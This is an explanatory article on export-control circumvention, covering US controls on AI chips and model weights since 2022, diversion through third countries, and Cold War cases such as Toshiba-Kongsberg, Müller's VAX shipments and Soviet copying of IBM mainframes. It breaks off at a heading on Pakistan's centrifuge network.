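# How export controls are circumvented: routing through third countries, domestic development, and the control of AI chips and models

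## What export controls restrict and how they are circumvented

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. Many cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The same machine tool can cut propellers for tankers and for submarines, and the same computer chip can run a chatbot or a weapons simulation. Governments usually require sellers to get permission for particular goods, destinations and customers rather than banning the trade outright, since most of it is harmless and earns their own companies money.

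Buyers who cannot get that permission have two main ways around the controls. Routing means buying the goods through companies in third countries. Domestic development means making a substitute at home, often with foreign parts or designs. Both are at least as old as the Cold War, and Chinese buyers have used both since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

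### The parts of a dual-use control

Most disputes over AI chips arise under US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's dual-use controls and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under one entry and computers that contain them under another. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100, made by the US market leader Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Officials and sellers can use a data sheet to check whether a chip exceeds a TPP threshold, but chip designers can also design to stay under it. Nvidia has modified a series of chips for China in response to new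 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

A seller must apply for a licence to send a listed item to any country for which the rules require one. BIS publishes the policy under which officials review applications. A "presumption of denial" means they will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The review policy can matter as much as the list. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS opened the way for Nvidia's H200 chip to go to China by changing only the presumption, while keeping the chip on the list and the licence requirement in force.

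Export controls depend on the customer as well as the destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that rules on end users and end uses can also cover goods that are not on the control list. A listing applies to a named organisation, so it may miss a sister company under another name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend each listing automatically to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, but it has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 as part of tariff negotiations with China, the Congressional Research Service reports. For AI chips, the licence requirement also depends on where a company's headquarters are. A subsidiary in Dubai, for example, needs a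 licence if its parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS restated this in guidance summarised in a law firm's note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

All this depends on what the seller knows. According to the law firm MassPoint, the legal definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller who wilfully avoids the facts counts as knowing them. BIS's "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lists more than two dozen red flags. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer declines the installation that normally comes with the product, a customer offers cash for something expensive that buyers usually finance, or a freight forwarder is listed as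 the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must inquire and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, hold back the goods or bring the matter to BIS. Without a red flag, the seller has no duty to "go behind" the customer's representations, which matters a great deal for routing through third countries.

US rules also apply to goods after they leave the country. Re-exporting them from one foreign country to another can require a US licence. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that were never in the United States but were made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS used it in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. Foreign products normally fall outside US jurisdiction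 if they have little US content, usually up to 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service notes that a single US chip is now enough to bring the chipmaking equipment covered by the 2024 rule under US jurisdiction.

The last part of the system is the end-use check, an inspection to confirm that an item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer said. Officials may visit before they grant a licence or after delivery. They need the host government's cooperation, can reach only a small share of shipments, and can establish only where the goods are on the day of the visit. Sellers sometimes inspect too. One $120 million order of Nvidia chips, arranged by a broker who goes by "William", was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's own staff. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, nonetheless lists the order among alleged diversions,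 meaning deliveries to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow.

### Why several suppliers have to agree

If two countries make the same machine and only one restricts it, buyers can order it from the other. BIS accounts for this in its licensing policy. It reviews a license application for an item under its chipmaking and supercomputer controls case by case if a foreign product outside those controls does the same job.

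Supplier countries have therefore built committees to coordinate their lists. Through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the United States and its allies agreed between 1949 and 1994 on what to withhold from the communist countries, though many restricted goods still reached them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, sets common guidelines for exports of nuclear material and of dual-use goods that could serve a weapons programme. Since 1996, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have kept shared lists of conventional arms and dual-use technology, but each decides for itself which licences to grant.

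The supply chain for advanced chips is unusually concentrated, so an agreement among fewer countries is still useful. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's H200, and US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chipmaking equipment, to align some of their controls on China. Where agreement is missing or slow, the foreign direct product rule partly replaces it by binding foreign companies directly. The rule works only while those companies need US technology.

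### Routing through third countries

Controls on routing through third countries are weak where the exporter relies on the buyer's statement about who will use the goods. Suppose that in early 2026 a US manufacturer sells fifty servers with advanced AI chips to a distributor in Singapore. Neither the distributor nor its parent is Chinese, so the sale needs no licence. The manufacturer checks the distributor against the Entity List and asks who will use the servers, because BIS treats an order with an uncertain final owner as a red flag, especially for advanced computing. The distributor names a data-centre company in Malaysia and supplies a signed statement. The manufacturer accepts the statement and lawfully ships the servers.

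The distributor then delivers the servers to the Malaysian company, a re-export that is also lawful without a licence. The company has a registration, a website and perhaps a hall with some racks, but it is a front company, one that poses as the real buyer to hide the final one. A few weeks later it passes the servers to a broker, who ships them to Hong Kong under another description. This shipment is the first step that breaks US law, because it needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. A company in mainland China then buys the servers from a reseller. Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so the trade there can be fairly open.

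US jurisdiction covers the goods throughout, but officials lose track of them at the second step, when the Malaysian company receives them. By then the manufacturer has met its duty, the distributor holds a plausible document, and BIS has no application on file because nobody needed to submit one. Only the parties arranging the next shipment know about it. To discover it, officials need something outside the paperwork, such as an inspection, an informant or a mismatch between what a company bought and what it could plausibly house. All the diversion cases Epoch AI collected went through middlemen of some kind.

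Requiring a licence for the first sale lets officials see the buyer's name earlier, but does not by itself show whether the buyer's statement is true. BIS introduced this requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The line between evading controls through third countries and doing lawful business is not sharp. Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, is legal in itself, and ports like Singapore and Hong Kong depend on it. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, so no chip has to cross a border. This was generally lawful until the November 2026 rule required a licence for large arrangements of this kind.

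### Making a substitute at home

The term "indigenous" is used loosely for three different kinds of work. In original design, a country's engineers develop their own product, which takes skilled people, time and usually several failed generations of the product. In copying, they take apart a foreign product or work from its plans. This saves much of the design effort but leaves them with a model that its original makers may already have replaced. In assembly from foreign inputs, a domestic company puts its own name on a product but imports the parts that are hardest to make.

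Real programmes combine all three, and the combination determines where a control can still be effective. A Chinese company may design an AI chip itself but still need a foreign factory to make it, foreign machines to equip a Chinese factory, or foreign memory to use with it. US officials have targeted each of these. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use US design software, which observers read as an attempt to stop those firms from sending chip designs to factories in places like Taiwan. In May 2025 BIS assessed that Huawei had likely developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls. If that is right, China's leading domestic substitute was partly a product of circumvention, and routing and domestic development overlap, because companies may route the inputs rather than the finished chip.

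China's domestic chip industry can also legally buy much of what it needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy still allows access to some chipmaking equipment and software, older production technology, materials, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff, among other things. Chinese suppliers' market share is therefore a poor measure of China's independence from foreign technology. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers will hold 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. That figure counts chips by brand, regardless of whether they were made with foreign equipment or contain foreign memory.

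### Denial, delay and higher cost

Whether an export control works depends on its aim. It may be meant to deny the target useful quantities of a technology, to delay its access, or to make it spend more money or effort, or accept lower quality, for the same capability. Governments tend to state these aims together. The Congressional Research Service describes US chip policy as both restricting China's access and slowing its development, and a control could easily slow development while failing to restrict access.

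The evidence for each aim is also different. Denial is measured by how much computing capacity reaches China. Epoch AI counts this in H100-equivalents, which express the capacity of different chips as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity for AI. If the aim is denial, that is a serious failure. If the aim is to raise China's costs, the evidence is in resale prices. Epoch AI finds that these could reach one and a half times or twice the manufacturer's price, and in one case servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. By this measure the controls had some effect, though the higher prices may not matter much to a buyer with enough money.

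Delay is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the control. The main objection to controls also concerns delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in these sales, though that does not make the argument wrong. But the Chinese government adopted its plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030 in 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused that ambition. They may have sped up the work, and may also have deprived it of tools. The net effect differs from case to case and has to be determined from evidence.

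### Chips, servers, memory and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models. These chips contain billions of transistors, and only a few companies have the equipment and skill to make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). They also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is in short supply and few companies make it, so export controls can target it as well as the processors. BIS imposed controls on HBM in December 2024.

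Companies usually buy AI chips in servers, each of which typically holds eight chips along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws around ten kilowatts, so a thousand of these servers need a building and about as much power as a small town.

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. The file is easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. BIS guidance treats help with training certain models for foreign companies as a red flag because the weights, "due to their digital nature", may easily end up in another country. That guidance refers to a control on weights that the AI Diffusion Rule introduced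 in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry for weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster.

Chips are easier to stop than files because they come from a handful of factories, pass through customs and can be in only one place. They are also easier to count. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued roughly 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That gap does not prove smuggling, but nobody could make a similar comparison for files. Chips are still hard to stop and to count. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

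### US controls on AI chips since October 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022 with rules on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. The US government later blocked sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) covers this arrangement.

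| Date | US decision | Effect on sales to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | Strongest chips blocked; Nvidia designs weaker versions | BIS; Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS adds TPP and performance density (processing power relative to chip area) to the test | Several of the weaker versions blocked too | Congressional Research Service |
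| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM for the whole of China | Foreign memory for Chinese AI chips restricted | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 | H20 sales halt | Becher |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume | Legal again, but China then restricts H20 imports | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to approved customers, with 25 percent of proceeds going to the US government | No change until BIS acts | ABC News |
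| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Licensed sales possible | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access through foreign data centres and adds licence requirements for five countries | Aimed at chips outside China | Morrison Foerster |

As of early December 2026, US law lets sellers apply for licences to export chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Under the January rule, the seller must certify that US customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese recipient must screen its remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment,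 so chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, and a 25 percent tariff applies when they arrive. Exports from any other country, sales to Chinese companies abroad, and exports of stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. BIS reportedly refused a licence in November 2025 even for the B30, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler justified the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

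Deliveries have lagged well behind what the law allows. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that China granted case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export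 rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so China's import policy kept those chips from the mainland.

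## The Soviet bloc: machine tools, smuggled computers and copied mainframes

During the Cold War, Soviet organisations used false licence papers, chains of trading companies, espionage and copying to get around CoCom's restrictions. Much of this is documented, partly because one sale led to a court case in Tokyo and partly because a KGB officer photographed thousands of the agency's documents. But most of the figures come from US officials who were arguing for tighter controls at the time.

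### How CoCom worked

In September 1985 CoCom's fifteen members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland and Spain. No treaty bound them, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement". The members' representatives worked in Paris from January 1950 and kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods. Every member had to agree before an item went on a list. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block.

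National officials decided on individual sales. A Japanese manufacturer, for example, applied to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which compared the product with Japan's own version of the list. If officials judged it to be below the limits, they could approve the sale without consulting CoCom in Paris. A member could also depart from the agreed standards, because it had no legal duty to follow them. In 1951 the US Congress passed a law under which countries could lose US aid if they let strategic goods through to the Soviet bloc, but this threat mattered less as Europe and Japan recovered from the war.

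CoCom itself could check almost nothing. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, according to figures Wrubel takes from Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who wanted stricter controls. Before 1976 it had no computer system and no military advisers. Senior officials from the member countries first met there in 1982, more than thirty years after CoCom's founding.

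In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ease tensions partly through trade, and US companies wanted to sell. Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, that the United States weakened the committee by seeking more exceptions than any other member while urging the others to be strict. Computers were the hardest case. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss describes a review of computer exports that he ran for the Nixon administration. It led to a compromise in March 1974. The United States would allow sales of moderately more powerful computers, restrict the technology for making them and prohibit exports of the largest ones.

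### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools for cutting ship propellers. A propeller blade is twisted, so a milling machine has to move and tilt its cutter in several directions at once to cut it accurately. Engineers call each controlled direction an axis. CoCom's members banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes.

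Around 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 percent owned by the electronics group Toshiba. The president of Toshiba Machine told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. In April 1981 the parties agreed on four MBP-110 milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes them as two storeys high, more than 220 tonnes each and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. According to the Tokyo District Court (1988), each machine had nine axes because it paired two five-axis controllers that shared one axis.

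Toshiba Machine told MITI that it was selling a different model, the TDP 70/110, which had only two independent axes and would help a civilian plant in Leningrad improve the electric power supply. The controllers came from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, which told Norway's trade ministry that they were for simpler machines. Both ministries approved. Kongsberg's employees restored the machines to their full capability in Leningrad, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987. In a second deal, worth $10.7 million, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines without involving Kongsberg and described them as drilling machines. All eight machines from the two deals went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, and the five-axis machines were working by late 1984.

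In this case, the manufacturers shipped directly to the Soviet Union, without a front company in a third country, under valid licences obtained with false technical descriptions. The committee in Paris required unanimous approval for controlled exports, but a machine described as falling below the limits never had to go before it. Toshiba Machine even invited Soviet officials to its plant to see the machines run. A MITI engineer on the same visit could presumably have discovered the false description by counting the axes.

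Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. Neither account credits a licensing officer or an inspector with the discovery. According to King's College London, both may be true. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case dates the CIA's knowledge of the sale to 1986, when the five-axis machines had been running for at least a year.

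Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more in sales, and barred the export broker C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Two senior executives of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, although the parent said its subsidiary had misled it too. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In the United States, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Tech Monitor reported that the US government also suspended both firms' blanket authority to obtain American goods, so officials had to approve sensitive items one by one. Japanese prosecutors could not bring charges over the machines themselves because the three-year limit had run out before the arrests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the court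 convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives over parts and software they supplied later.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Much of the anger rested on a claim that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a turning propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily. A smoother, more exactly shaped blade creates fewer bubbles at a given speed. Critics of the sale alleged that Soviet submarines had become twenty times quieter in a very short time, at a cost to the US Navy of between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had a good way to estimate it.

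The machines were certainly capable of this kind of work, and there is some evidence that the shipyard did it. Toshiba employees who visited the shipyard described a "very twisted propeller" on a milling machine, with a shape suited to quiet submarines. In 1988 the Pentagon still listed submarine technology among Moscow's illegal acquisitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

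The timing does not fit the claim well. Only two of the four large machines were in place by December 1983, and a new submarine takes years to design and build. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already much quieter than earlier Soviet attack submarines. By then the Soviet Navy also had a strong reason to make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to the KGB from the late 1960s until 1985, had probably shown it how easily the US Navy could follow them. The quieting work also drew on other Western equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), published before the Toshiba affair became public, lists an acoustic spectrum analyser that Soviet military intelligence had obtained for this purpose. Much of a submarine's noise at low speed comes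 from pumps, gears and turbines, which a propeller mill does not make quieter.

The machines probably helped with later boats and sped up the production of good propellers, in a programme already well under way. Even the blog Russian Defense Policy, which blames the sale for quieter submarines, says the effect came "eventually" and names the improved Akula class and its successors. The affair is strong evidence that exporters can get around a control by describing goods falsely, but how much military harm followed is much less certain.

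### Richard Müller's VAX computers

Richard Müller, a West German trader (spelled "Mueller" in US documents), described his goods accurately but named a false buyer. He had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 75 companies that he had run at one time in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. It estimated that he delivered goods worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983.

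His best-known shipment contained seven VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. A VAX was smaller than a mainframe but powerful enough for engineering work, and the basic model cost at least $250,000. *U.S. Fines Digital $1.5 Million* (Kilborn, 1984) reported that a New York company shipped the machines legally to an affiliate in South Africa. They were then sent by sea towards Hamburg and the Swedish port of Helsingborg, and from there were to continue to the Soviet Union. As in the more recent chip cases, the first sale was lawful and the diversion happened later, in a country where US officials had little reach.

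The seizures in November 1983 nearly failed. The Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due to spend seven hours in Hamburg, and US officials warned their West German colleagues only the day before. A judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but a panel of three appeal judges reversed that decision while the ship was still in port, according to Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the authorities in Helsingborg stopped more of the equipment an hour before it was due to leave, and called it "a complete US missile guiding system". That was an exaggeration, because a VAX was a general-purpose computer, and the Pentagon thought that the Soviet Union wanted these mainly for designing microchips.

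The seizure is a poor guide to how much Müller's companies delivered in all. In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), the agency's director, William Casey, wrote that customs officers had taken the VAXes and 30 tons of related equipment, but conceded that "much larger quantities" had got through by way of Müller's firms, others like them and dishonest Western manufacturers. Casey gave no figure. According to Tech Monitor, the Defense Department swapped the captured machines with the US Air Force for an IBM computer on which to track export licences, and a sign in the new computer centre thanked the KGB for its funding.

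A blacklist could do little against a trader with dozens of companies, as a separate set of sales shows. Müller had been under indictment in California since 1979, and in 1981 the US government put him on its list of forbidden customers. Between August 1981 and January 1983, Digital's West German subsidiary still sold VAX equipment to Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled. Digital said it had not realised at first that the firm was his. It paid a fine of $1.5 million, then the largest ever for an export violation, of which $400,000 would be returned if it stayed out of trouble for three years. Time reported that US officials assumed the computers had reached the Soviet Union but could not prove it.

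### The Farewell papers and the scale of acquisition

Müller was one supplier to a large system, and Western governments learned how it worked from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer. Vetrov evaluated stolen technology for Directorate T, the KGB unit responsible for scientific espionage, whose officers abroad were known as Line X. Under the code name Farewell, he gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to the people they had recruited. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Weiss, by then on Reagan's National Security Council staff, read the documents and concluded that Soviet research relied largely on Western research.

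The fullest public account is the 1985 Pentagon paper. It does not say which agency wrote it, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, seemed to hint that the CIA had when he told the recipient in a covering letter that he "may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). The paper describes two programmes. In the first, the Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, collected weapons designers' requests for particular documents and single pieces of equipment, and passed them to the intelligence services and other collectors. In the second, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, which had many intelligence officers on its staff, bought machines in quantity for factories.

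| | VPK programme | Trade diversion programme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve weapon designs and manufacturing methods | Equip and expand factories |
| Typical target | One sample, a blueprint, a test report | Dozens of furnaces or chip testers, or a whole production line |
| Volume | Over 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents in 1976–80 | Over 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s |
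| Money | About half a billion roubles a year set aside, or $1.4 billion | No total given; perhaps billions of dollars of hardware over two decades |
| Main channel | KGB, GRU (military intelligence) and East European services | Traders working for a fee or commission |

*Source: Office of the Secretary of Defense.*

About 90 percent of the 100,000 documents the Soviet Union acquired each year were unclassified, and its collectors found many of them in public databases and at scientific conferences. NASA documents were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. Legal trade was also large. Casey estimated that the Soviet Union had bought some $50 billion worth of Western equipment and machinery since 1970, and pointed out that the trucks that drove into Afghanistan came from a factory equipped with $1.5 billion of American and European machines. The Pentagon had identified more than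 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in illegal purchases. Most of the illegally purchased goods went through Europe, with a growing share through Asia.

These totals are one side's intelligence estimates and call for some caution. They rest on Soviet figures from officials who had to justify their budgets. The paper concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, though it judges the VPK's own estimates conservative. The Reagan administration published the findings while pressing its allies and American exporters to accept stricter rules. Representative Don Bonker complained in the broadcast *Technology Piracy* that what some people called a haemorrhage, others saw as "harassment of the business community".

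The reported success rates also differ. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the Pentagon paper says the VPK programme fully or partly met about one-third of its requirements in a year. Both could be right, since Line X was only one collector and requests not met in one year stayed open the next. The Pentagon took its lower figure as a sign that export controls and counterintelligence had some effect.

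Farewell's papers also made sabotage possible. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that the CIA use the KGB's shopping list to supply goods that would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines into a gas pipeline and defective plans into chemical plants. If Moscow found out, he reasoned, it would start to distrust everything Line X had collected. He reports that the programme had great success and that the Soviets never detected it, but he had proposed it himself. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which is easier to confirm, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed.

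### Copying the IBM System/360

Espionage and smuggling supplied samples, but the Soviet bloc needed thousands of computers, so it decided to build copies. Soviet engineers had designed capable machines of their own in the 1950s and 1960s, but these were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government chose to build a single series for the whole bloc, modelled on the System/360. Some leading designers objected, preferring their own designs or a partnership with the British company ICL. The new series was named ES EVM and is usually called Ryad.

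The main attraction of copying a mainframe was its software. A computer's architecture is the set of instructions and conventions that its programs rely on. Engineers who reproduce it exactly can run programs that others have spent years writing and correcting, even if the circuits inside are different. In *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), the computer scientist John McCarthy explained that if a program fails on an imperfect copy, the engineers cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the program or in the machine. With a perfect copy, he wrote, people with less skill and knowledge can adapt the programs. He also mentioned that East Germany had bought an IBM computer, which engineers used to find faults in the bloc's own software and attachments.

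Copying IBM's mainframes therefore required manuals, operating systems and working machines for comparison, and the same again for each new version IBM released. In one request from the mid-1970s, the VPK asked the KGB for technical documents on several models of the System/370, IBM's successor to the 360, including operating-system data from 1974 or later. It also asked for information about IBM's future projects.

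Soviet engineers also copied individual chips. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and they kept some of Intel's part number to avoid confusion. Copying became harder as chips grew more complex. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, copying the newer ones would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they fitted together and mastering the processing steps used to make the chips. For that reason, it expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind in microelectronics.

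The first Ryad computers appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first 360s and two years after it announced the 370. The Soviet bloc's counterpart to the 370 followed in the late 1970s, again about seven years behind. This pattern is central to the argument that copying kept the lag from closing. A copier cannot start until the original exists, and by the time the copy works, the original's makers have moved on. Even copying done perfectly and on schedule would have kept the bloc one generation behind, and the work took up engineers who might have worked on something else. The Pentagon paper makes a similar point about Soviet industry in general, which it says had to follow the West's direction in technological change.

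McCarthy therefore concluded that stopping a single shipment could delay Soviet copying even though earlier ones had got through. The seized VAXes included an advanced version, the 785. Without it, Soviet engineers would have to work from the older models that smugglers had already delivered and update their copy later. If that delayed the copy by six months, McCarthy thought the seizure mattered.

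The Soviet decision to copy IBM's mainframes can still be defended. It gave the bloc a common family of computers and a large body of working software, which its separate national designs had failed to provide. Nobody can show that the engineers who wanted an independent design would have kept up with IBM, given the factories and components they had.

### Did CoCom delay the Soviet Union?

Estimates of the Soviet lag differ. The 1985 paper says the lag in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six, and attributes most of that gain to acquired Western equipment. Casey gave similar figures, from ten years to about five. Yet Weiss reports that Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the country had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics, and was particularly struck that it had never made its own supercomputer. The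 estimates probably differ partly because they measured different things. A laboratory can produce a modern chip years before factories can make it reliably and someone builds a good computer around it. The American estimates also supported an argument for tighter controls, since a fast-closing gap was a reason to tighten them.

Weiss treats the Soviet Union's lack of a supercomputer as evidence that denial worked. Line X did not obtain a design, Soviet scientists could not produce one, and the 1974 rule had blocked purchases from the West. The inference is reasonable for a product that very few companies made and that was hard to hide. It is less convincing for ordinary computers and chips, which arrived in large numbers. As many as 100 million integrated circuits may have reached the bloc in a year.

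The strongest alternative explanation is that the Soviet economy would have lagged even without export controls. Even the Pentagon paper attributes the continuing dependence on Western technology mainly to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation. Thane Gustafson, whose work Wrubel cites, argued that Soviet industry could not benefit fully from imported products because it failed to combine them with its own. If so, Soviet industry would have gained little from some of the technology CoCom withheld, and some of what CoCom let through did little harm.

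This led to a dispute about what to control. The Bucy report, produced by a Defense Department task force on technology exports, urged officials to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, the equipment essential to production, and products that came with detailed technical information. By that reasoning, finished computers were less of a concern because they taught buyers little about how to make more. The 1985 paper argued that equipment sold without any training could still have lasting value, because Soviet buyers had asked mostly for hardware and either copied its designs or put it straight to work in factories. Both sides wanted strict control of the machines used to make and test chips.

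Controls also hurt the economies of the countries that imposed them. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), by a National Academy of Sciences panel, accepted that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was large and often successful. It also estimated that the US economy lost about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs to export controls in 1985, and recommended shorter lists and closer agreement with the allies. Mastanduno's history gives a political reason for keeping the lists short. Western European governments generally accepted a narrow embargo on goods of military value but resisted attempts to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, so a longer list risked losing their cooperation, on which the whole embargo depended.

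McCarthy thought the controls could at most delay the Soviet Union, since secrets do not keep indefinitely. The evidence supports that claim better than any stronger one. CoCom did not keep samples out of Soviet hands, and its effect on the Soviet lag cannot be separated from that of Soviet industry's own failings. But it did make the newest equipment slow, expensive and uncertain to obtain, and because the Soviet Union had chosen to copy foreign computers, delays in getting samples delayed its own machines.

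## Pakistan's centrifuges and the Khan network

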